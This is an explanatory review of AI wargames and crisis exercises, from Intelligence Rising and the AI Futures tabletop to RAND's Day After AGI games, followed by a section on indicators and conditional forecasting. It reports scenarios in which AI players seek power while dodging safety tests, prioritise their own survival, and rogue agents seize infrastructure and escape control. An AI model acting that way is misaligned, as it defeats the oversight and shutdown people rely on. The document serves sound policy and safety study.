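International agreements also recurred, as did challenges to their robustness. In the earlier games, teams found agreement easier when they began cooperating early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology near completion. Avin and colleagues concluded that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to do well, but this is largely built into the rules, since one careless developer makes every team lose. The finding about early cooperation is more informative, because the rules don't require teams to start talking early.

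### The AI Futures Project's tabletop

The AI Futures Project's own game grew out of the exercises its team ran while writing *AI 2027*. It moves through the calendar much more slowly. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a Montreal session whose scenario begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays everyone else and rolls dice when a result is uncertain.

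Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in another session and described the start of it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players for the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler first rolled dice to set his character's values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. He also realised that his character would soon be far cleverer than he was, so his plans would probably all be worse than those of a real superintelligence.

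A turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. Six to eight turns fit into the three or four hours on the Montreal listing, so a session spans between six months and two years. Turn length affects what players learn about lead time. In a two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, a government can pass a law and have it in force by the next turn, but in a one-month turn it has to manage with the laws and staff it already has, as a real government would if the forecast were right. Short turns are worse at showing slow effects, such as those on employment. One AI wargame is meant to show both immediate constraints and slow effects, with three turns of six to twelve months and a jump of several years after each.

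A participant in two AI Futures sessions has described their different outcomes. In the first, an unusually capable and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was unusually capable and worried, while the American government and companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China had little to offer the United States, which had far more computing power and more international influence, and the AIs won easily.

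The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act, and Kokotajlo thought China's player could have been bolder. With only one run of each version, it's unclear whether China was held back by a lack of leverage, a lack of time, or a cautious player. The games therefore don't show that only the United States can bring about a pause.

Two smaller observations from the same session are more useful because people can check them without trusting the game. The AI player wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. Anyone with access to a company's real tests can check whether they have the same weakness. Later in the game, missiles destroyed much of the world's computing capacity, which made Taiwan's chip production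 more important. Suppose a month of chip production normally adds 3% to the world's stock. If an attack destroys 70% of the stock, the same month's production adds 10% to what is left. A security planner could calculate this without a game, but might not think to do so.

### A game about living with AGI

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how the development and deployment of AGI affect relations between states. The game focuses on national leaders who are trying to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The early Intelligence Rising games typically stopped when radically transformative AI emerged, so players could learn little from them about what happens to countries afterwards.

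RAND set out to learn from designing the game as well as from playing it. That makes sense because the designers must decide how quickly AGI makes a country richer or militarily stronger, which economists disagree about. If Tsunami's designers assume a fast effect, a state that gets AGI six months early may gain a decisive advantage, whereas a slow effect gives its rivals time to catch up.

### Who plays and who decides

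People who spend an afternoon role-playing the arrival of superintelligence are probably not typical of cabinet ministers or chief executives. Participants in the Montreal session were also advised to read *AI 2027* beforehand, so they could know the expected storyline before they played. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that he would like to run his game for a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration.

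It is hard to say which way this skews the results. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they leaned towards helping others, and people who worry about AI risk may well lean that way. If so, the races in Intelligence Rising are all the more striking. But one objection, published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, is that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life doesn't. A player with two actions and half an hour will generally do something, while a real president can wait for another briefing. Games may therefore contain too many blockades and missile strikes.

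Even when dice decide what happens, the facilitator influences the results by setting the odds. In a six-turn game where China tries to steal a model every turn, about 26% of games will include a successful theft if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and about 74% will if each has a 20% chance. Players might find either chance reasonable, and a facilitator who ran dozens of games with one of them would form a firm impression of how often theft happens, based on the odds they had chosen.

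Earlier exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, and players in the AI Futures tabletop exercise now act out the pace of AI progress it forecasts. A session that unfolds much like the scenario is therefore not independent support for it. Running more sessions also cannot test whether AI will advance that fast, because the facilitator takes the speed as given.

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, designers of Intelligence Rising, have answered several of these points. They acknowledged that their timeline was sped up and that experts disagree about whether such rapid change is likely, and they told players about this bias in every debrief. They argued that they couldn't run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, that a faster story is more engaging, and that preparing decision-makers is extremely important if transformative effects do come within decades. This is a good defence of using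 the game to rehearse decisions, and much the same reasoning Karnofsky gave for nearcasting, but it gives no reason to believe the game's dates.

Their broader defence is that the game, a tabletop exercise, is mainly for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it that way, though they think its wide range of possible actions also makes it useful for exploring futures. Avin and colleagues also point to forecasting research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than people who thought about it alone. For teaching, it matters less whether an invasion of Taiwan has a 10% or a 30% chance after a chip ban, as long as players come away thinking about how rivals might react. But the odds matter more when facilitators offer policymakers lessons about how AI races tend to go, because those lessons depend on them.

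The same three facilitators ran the games and then supplied the lessons. A specialist questioned them, which probably reduced the risk that one person's favourite story would dominate, and players could object during the debriefs. Neither step helps much with assumptions that everyone in the room shares. Large military wargames often have a "white cell", one or more people explicitly assigned to rule on moves. An AI game could give this job to somebody who didn't design the game and doubts its premise. Organisers could also have two facilitators rule separately on the same moves and compare the results before anyone draws conclusions.

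The time these exercises take is a practical obstacle. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of effort on a shorter version of Intelligence Rising and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours. A player who had tried an AI Futures session of more than six hours and a similar 90-minute game thought they had learned about as much from each, but both his view and theirs are impressions. The same player wished the facilitator in either game had been able to do more than make hurried rulings on people's cleverest ideas.

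### Language models at the table

Some designers now use language models for part of the work. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article published by the CIA, describes software that uses them to help design, play, judge and analyse open-ended wargames. Snow Globe can respond to any move a player makes and introduce unexpected events that fit the game. Its developers report that it has contributed meaningfully, which is encouraging, but they are again assessing their own work.

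Smaller projects use a model as the facilitator. Rai, in *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI*, describes a "Game Master" model that combines players' actions into a narrative. In a game from Contrary Research, the AI updates every team's scores after each round, and each team's scores stay hidden from the others until the end. The timed phases of a round take six and a half minutes, compared with about half an hour for a turn of the AI Futures tabletop.

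The main attraction of using AI models as players is speed. A War on the Rocks article argues that separating the effects of players' backgrounds, their moods and the judge's biases would take more games than even a well-funded team could run with human players. Models could play many more. But a thousand games judged by one model would still reflect that model's assumptions about the world. If it overestimates the chance that a chip ban leads to war, more games will produce a more precise estimate that is still too high.

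They would be better suited to finding out which assumptions matter. An organiser could replay the game with a worried, capable China a few hundred times, starting half the runs nine months before superintelligence and the other half two years before. If China kept losing even with two years, lack of time would be a poor explanation for its defeat, at least in that model's simulation of the world.

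## Crisis games: responding to an AI emergency in two hours

In RAND's Day After AGI games, players enter an emergency that has already begun, try to work out what is happening, and advise the President of the United States on how to respond. The games take two hours because they skip nearly everything that the longer role-plays spend an afternoon on, such as training models, buying chips and negotiating treaties over six turns.

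Crisis games were used to study other threats before AI. In the mid-1990s, RAND ran exercises called "The Day After . . ." on attacks against computer networks, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players. RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

In RAND's report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they think crisis games suit AGI because its effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that they doubt the US government can deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises that force a response. The games mostly leave out the possibility that Congress could still pass useful rules beforehand, since every session starts after that chance has gone.

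### A committee meeting with one surprise

Ten to 16 people play the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players speak for their departments but don't have to imitate any real secretary. They need no preparation, so RAND can invite busy senior people and run the same scenario again with a different group.

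In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Players question the expert, then discuss what the country should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. The second turn opens with an inject, a new development that is usually bad news but sometimes just sends the crisis in another direction. The committee repeats the discussion and reviews its earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

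RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's first recommendation doesn't change what happens next. This means the game doesn't rely on odds chosen by a facilitator, as the longer games do, but players never find out whether their advice would have worked. Two hours also leaves little time to think. Even without briefings, thirteen players sharing the time equally would get about nine minutes each. The games are therefore better at showing what experienced people would recommend first than what they would recommend after a week.

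The games are normally set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics, technology and weak points the same as today's except where the scenario changes them. Karnofsky's nearcasting uses the same simplification.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then look for the issues that players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the playbooks they wanted (plans written in advance for a particular kind of emergency). Notetakers also record needs that players only implied, so some of the gaps listed in the after-action reports are the analysts' inferences.

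### Two Moonshots: how long does a lead last?

Predd and colleagues report that in the first turn of Two Moonshots, when the committee had heard only about the Chinese AGI programme, players argued over what was holding American companies back. To speed these companies up, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they also saw a chance to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

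The American company's claim to have reached AGI may mean that the race is over, or the company may be exaggerating to get the government's help. The committee has to judge this technical claim without being able to check it. China's 12-month deadline also depends on a technical claim that the committee can't check.

Much of the advice depended on whether players believed in a lasting first-mover advantage. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lead that nobody can close, arriving a month late is a permanent loss, but a month matters much less if rivals catch up within half a year. Players who saw a large advantage took more seriously the options that might speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

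An example with invented numbers shows why the question matters so much. Suppose that sabotaging the Chinese programme would raise America's chance of getting there first from 50% to 70%, but would also add a 5% chance of war. Sabotage makes sense only if the benefit of being first is more than a quarter as large as the harm from a war (0.05 ÷ 0.20). A player who expects a permanent lead may well think the benefit is that large, but one who expects China to catch up in six months probably won't.

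Players also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

How players defined AGI also affected how urgent the crisis seemed. Someone who pictures a very good office worker can imagine months of hiring decisions and committee meetings before much changes, but someone who pictures a system that improves itself every week can't. So two players can accept every fact in the briefing and still give opposite advice. Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the system does what the company claims and how long the company's lead will last. The lead is much harder to assess, because that requires a forecast about rivals as well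 as a test of the system.

### Robot Insurgency: one attack, several suspects

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the game, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

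The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

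These responses conflict. A country that has just mobilised against China in the Taiwan Strait will struggle to get China's help with a rogue AI the following week. But players were uncomfortable waiting for certainty, and those who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues put the need to identify the attacker quickly at the top of their findings. The scenario made that result close to certain, since it withholds the attacker's identity for the whole first turn. The steps players were ready to take without knowing who was responsible are more informative. Players would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An official could start on all of these before any attack.

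Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but found they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to unplug first. Many of the machines' makers would be abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised system might ignore an order sent over a network. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in the country would also be valuable to an attacker.

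In the second turn every group tried to counterattack, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Every group also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that an AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised the telecommunications all these plans relied on. That objection undermines nearly everything else the groups proposed, and an organiser who ran the game only once would have had a three-in-four chance of missing it, which is a good reason to run a scenario several times.

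The four committees differed widely in membership. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third run's 12 players included one person with government experience and nine junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth came from government. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. All four committees still asked for a line of communication with Beijing, so the request probably doesn't come from one profession's habits.

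The fact that players wanted a capability is still weak evidence that it would help. For example, fast attribution might change little if the government could not isolate the systems under attack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues plan further runs in which players might be able to attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If those committees gave much the same advice as the earlier ones, the added capability would look less important than the earlier players had thought.

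The scenario's date is also a problem. RAND published its account on 22 October 2025, and the fictional attack takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A reader who took the date seriously would have had at most a few months to build anything on the list.

### Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has a system called LING MAO, which automates software engineering, including finding and repairing weaknesses in code. As LING MAO comes online, the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks because the weaknesses it exploited are disappearing. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive.

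RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, many players argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or using whatever access remained before it vanished. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Because their access will be worthless within a week, the scenario itself pushes players to escalate, on top of any bias towards action that games already have.

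Still, the players were ready to strike while knowing very little. They couldn't tell whether the Chinese state had ordered the attacks, an AI had escaped its operators' control, or someone else was exploiting the confusion. Faster, Please! adds that they lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. Getting that information wouldn't require spying, because American companies own the models.

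In the game Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create. It causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the game ten times with 119 participants. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that players' advice depended partly on whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes their nature. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and states likely to misuse them. The two questions are connected because if a model mainly helps people who already have the training, a government can watch a fairly small group, but if it lets almost anyone make such weapons, watching people won't be enough.

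Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This is probably the most robust measure in the series, since detecting new diseases early would be useful even if AGI never arrived and the next pandemic had a natural origin.

### Emergencies that build up slowly

RAND has used the two-hour meeting format for both cyberattacks and mass unemployment, though it fits a cyberattack more naturally. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) combine 26 games from two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. The players came from government, business, civil society and think tanks in the United States, Europe and Asia.

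In almost every game, players warned that AGI could remove whole categories of jobs faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also saw a danger to public finances. For example, if taxes on wages supply half of a government's revenue and total wages fall by a fifth, revenue drops by a tenth just as more people need support. Players feared that a few AI companies could grow powerful enough to resist oversight. They also found no way to avoid the dilemma created by competition with China, because adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home, while slowing down might weaken their country's economic and geopolitical position.

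Shenk, Girven and colleagues recommend monitoring the job market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it starts once job losses pass a set level. They also suggest piloting shorter working weeks, universal basic income and national service before a crisis makes calm discussion impossible. A basic income pilot, for example, might take years to produce useful results.

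The seven Societal Warfare games connect economic grievances to national security. China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI, job losses and safety, and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) report that players thought the campaign succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. If that is right, correcting falsehoods would achieve little. Players also struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and noted that state and local officials might face the campaign before federal officials had told them anything. The players included law students, academics, RAND researchers and former federal officials, who probably don't share the public distrust they were judging.

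| Games | Runs | When | Known players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 | Not specified |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | From spring 2025 | 50, a third of them current or former officials |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior officials |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025–April 2026 | Former officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers |
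| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025–May 2026 | Former officials, business, civil society, think tanks |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025–February 2026 | Not specified |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025–February 2026 | Not specified |

The run counts can't be added to get a total, because RAND uses some games in more than one synthesis. The synthesis on loss of control covers a period in which, according to RAND, social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. It draws on five scenarios: Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Remote Control, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. Business and Civil Society is also in the economic synthesis, and Cyber Surprise has its own report. The synthesis on Europe selects games by place, including both games RAND held there and games with European scenarios, so it overlaps with the others.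 Girven earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people in each two-hour game.

### What players keep asking for

Several gaps come up again in crises that otherwise have little in common.

| Gap | Games that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Judging quickly what an AI system can do | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, economic games, Societal Warfare |
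| Finding out who is behind an attack | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare |
| An agreed way of working with AI companies | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, economic games, Societal Warfare |
| Plans written before the crisis | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Viral Uplift, economic games, Societal Warfare |
| Channels to allies or rivals | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, economic games, Societal Warfare |
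| Early warning | Viral Uplift (disease), economic games (job losses) |

These games are certain to find gaps, because RAND's analysts look for missing capabilities and playbooks in every session, and players can request anything without paying for it or giving up something else. Agreement between two syntheses is also weak evidence when both draw on some of the same games. The kinds of gaps found are more informative than their number. A pandemic, a cyberattack and a wave of unemployment call for different experts, yet players in most of these crises wanted somebody in government who understood the AI systems involved.

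Getting that expertise is difficult. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need a partnership with AI companies to analyse a rogue system quickly. But in Two Moonshots, the company making the technical claim is also asking for the government's support, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues recommend evaluating advanced systems independently instead of relying on what companies report. A partnership would help during a cyberattack, but it would be a poor way to check a partner's own claims. The government probably needs some experts of its own, and because hiring them and getting them security clearances takes time, this request is among the most urgent if timelines are short.

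Britain has already rejected a version of another request, an "authority of last resort" with the power to stop autonomous AI models in an emergency. Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Cabinet Office rejected the idea on the grounds that the country can't simply turn AI off. A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a strong argument against relying on a national switch to end a global threat, but a weaker one against what RAND's players mostly wanted, which was to disconnect vulnerable machines and infrastructure on their own territory, wherever the AI attacking them was running.

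### Exercises by other governments

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a slower, day-long exercise in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Unlike RAND's players, they received a background paper in advance. They discussed five possible states of the world in 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), rather than responding to a single emergency.

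The organisers built the five scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In AI Stall, capabilities barely advance. In Precarious Precipice, AI is powerful but short of AGI, and society is fragile because of how it depends on AI. The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI). Two or more actors control such systems in Hypercompetition, one actor does in Hyperpower, and nobody does in Rogue ASI.

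Some of the suggested responses conflict. For a stall, the workshop's organisers propose encouraging people to adopt AI, but one of the dangers in Precarious Precipice is that people gradually hand over too many decisions to it. A ministry that pushed adoption hard because it expected a stall might regret it. All three superintelligence scenarios lead to international cooperation, on which the view from Ottawa differs from an American committee's. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare the ground for agreements that those powers could join later.

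The workshop's organisers mainly conclude that governments should prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and possibly within one or two. The workshop isn't evidence for those dates, because the organisers chose scenarios to highlight neglected risks and drew their key messages partly from existing literature. The public summary is dated 2026, so at least nine months passed between the workshop and publication, which is most of the organisers' shortest timeline of one year.

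Other official work in 2026 has mostly consisted of written scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four, meant to help officials question their assumptions. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes a similar set from Britain's Government Office for Science. Written scenarios don't require anyone to make a decision in front of colleagues, so they won't reveal practical problems such as a committee lacking a working telephone line. But officials can test a policy against them at any time, without assembling a dozen senior people.

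EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October 2026 that the G7 intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to increasingly interconnected financial services. Officials haven't set a date. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has announced work to prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. In LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he cites a rogue OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website earlier in the year. A small part of Robot Insurgency's opening, which was fiction in spring 2025, has since happened.

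### What the companies rehearse

AI companies also run exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They most likely have in mind a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major incident within six to 12 months. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and that the scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

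The initial event could appear in a RAND game, but RAND's committees try to stop the attack, while the executives in the Axios account are thinking about the public and political revolt that follows it. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints the Axios report, describes their main activity as a race to educate members of Congress. They don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. They assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles, including an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure and the many open models that anyone can already download.

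The AI companies' scenario planning is competent but also serves their own interests, and outsiders can't see how they divide their effort between containing an attack and preparing for congressional hearings. RAND's players wanted quick technical help from AI companies and a way to coordinate shutdowns with the firms that build and run connected machines. A joint exercise could test whether that help would arrive, but the companies would need to bring the engineers who can revoke a model's access as well as the people who talk to Congress.

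Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched" in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*. He may be right. If no swarm appears, a hospital's practice at working without its network would still help it through an ordinary ransomware attack, but a briefing for Congress on rogue swarms would be wasted.

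## Tying a scenario to evidence: indicators, conditional forecasts and triggers

No exercise can settle whether Notch or Amodei is right about swarms of AI agents, because the organisers write the swarm into the script. But an organisation can write down in advance what it would expect to see in the real world if the script were right, and if it were wrong. An indicator is an observation that is more likely under one scenario than under another.

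The procedure is to work through the assumptions the scenario depends on, one at a time. For example, a foundation that funds AI safety research might give a 20% chance to a short-timeline scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2028. Its entry for one assumption might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | AI is already taking over research work inside the leading companies |
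| Observation | An outside evaluator confirms that AI leads at least half of the research work at one of them |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027 |
| Probability if the short scenario is true | 60% |
| Probability otherwise | 20% |
| Who checks | A named analyst who didn't write the scenario |
| What changes | If confirmed, the board reviews every grant that would pay off only after 2028 |

Without a deadline, a predicted observation that hasn't appeared never counts against the scenario. The deadline also has to leave time to act. If the foundation needs six months to redirect a grant, a result in June 2027 can help it prepare for 2028, but a result in September 2028 comes too late. The analyst should be someone who did not help write the scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to think it more likely and to see signs of it (Scoblic and Tetlock, *A Better Crystal Ball*, 2020).

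### How far one result should move a planner

The short scenario holds in 20 of 100 hypothetical futures that the foundation considers equally likely. An evaluator confirms the finding in 12 of those 20 (60%) and in 16 of the other 80 (20%). The short scenario therefore holds in 12 of the 28 futures with a confirmation, so by Bayes' theorem a confirmation should raise the foundation's probability from 20% to about 43%. If the deadline passes without one, the short scenario holds in 8 of the remaining 72 futures, and the probability falls to about 11%. The size of the rise depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here three to one, which moves the odds on the short scenario from 1:4 to 3:4.

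Now suppose the foundation watches for a new record on a popular coding test instead. It thinks a record by June 2027 is 90% likely in the short scenario and 80% likely otherwise. A record would raise the short scenario's probability only to about 22% (18 futures out of 82), however widely the press reported it. If no record came, the probability would fall to about 11% (2 out of 18), the same as when no confirmation comes. When an event is very likely in either case, its absence changes the estimate more than its occurrence does.

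Much AI news resembles the coding record. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment among the most robust signals of where timelines are heading, but by "robust" they mean that the signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts dates well. Investors would spend heavily if they believed AGI was two years away, whether or not they were right. Another rise in spending is therefore weak evidence for the short scenario, though a collapse would be stronger evidence against it.

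The 60% and the 20% are judgements. A colleague who thinks a confirmation is 40% likely without the short scenario should end up at 27% after seeing one, not 43%. If both people write their numbers down first, they can argue about the difference before either knows whether the confirmation will come.

Two independent indicators, each with a ratio of three to one, would together raise the 20% to 69%. But if the second comes from another evaluator reading the same company's data, the probability stays near the 43% that the first gives alone. Scores on coding tests and the share of a company's code that AI writes both rise when models get better at programming, so a planner who counts them as separate evidence will become too confident.

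### Question clusters

Planners want odds on whole scenarios, but forecasters can give odds only on narrow questions. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this as a gap between what people can measure and what they want to know.

Scoblic and Tetlock propose question clusters, sets of short-range questions whose answers together shift the odds among long-range scenarios. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa. A rise from 10% to 20% in the forecast for the island would interest the US Navy, but no one should conclude from that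 alone that China will be "triumphant". If forecasts about territory, growth and television all moved the same way, the United States might want to rethink its strategy. The questions cover different subjects so that no single event dominates.

Each question must pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform the economy soon?" fails. Questions that look precise can fail too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The question "Will a model pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" therefore fails the test, because the answer depends on which software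 counts.

A forecast can also give warning before the event. By the foundation's numbers, the chance of a confirmation by June is 28%. If good forecasters raise that to 60% in January, the foundation should already increase its probability of the short scenario from 20% to about 30%, provided the forecasters have learned nothing else that bears on that scenario.

This depends on the forecasters being good at the subject. In a tournament run for the US intelligence community, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that accuracy declines towards random guessing at three to five years. That seriously limits forecasts about China in 2050, but most of a short-timeline scenario falls within the usable period. The record on AI is more worrying. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment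 by Jacob Steinhardt, run from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margins. They were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. A foundation that relied on such forecasters would get its warnings late.

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a working procedure, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman. A team breaks each scenario into drivers, then signals, then questions that forecasters can answer. As forecasts change, the team revises the scenarios and briefs policymakers, ideally in step with their planning cycle. An annual cycle would be too slow for short timelines. If AI's ability at some task doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly briefings.

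### Conditional trees

Someone still has to choose the questions for the cluster. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find good ones. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might lead to an outcome, with a number on each link showing how much that event would raise or lower the outcome's probability.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability substantially. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria, and eight superforecasters spent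 about a minute judging each one. A shortlist went into a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. The researchers then compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

They compared the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects an answer to change her forecast, weighting each possible answer by its probability. They expressed it as a percentage, which can be read as the average share of uncertainty about the outcome that the answer would remove. For the foundation, the evaluator's confirmation would score about 12% on this scale and the coding record about 1%.

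Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding ineffectually, scored 6.3%. The second, about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, scored 3.6%. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

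Even the top question would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty, so the foundation's 12% looks optimistic. But extinction by 2100 is a distant outcome, and an outcome two years away may well have stronger indicators.

The study is small, and its ranking of individual questions is fragile. All eight superforecasters who rated the questions thought extinction less than 1% likely. The question about lost freedoms had a high average partly because of one person with a strong opinion. The one-minute judgements predicted the later ratings poorly, so some of the best questions may have been discarded. The ratings also record how much people expect to change their minds, and they may not actually do so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten questions from the project open for public forecasts.

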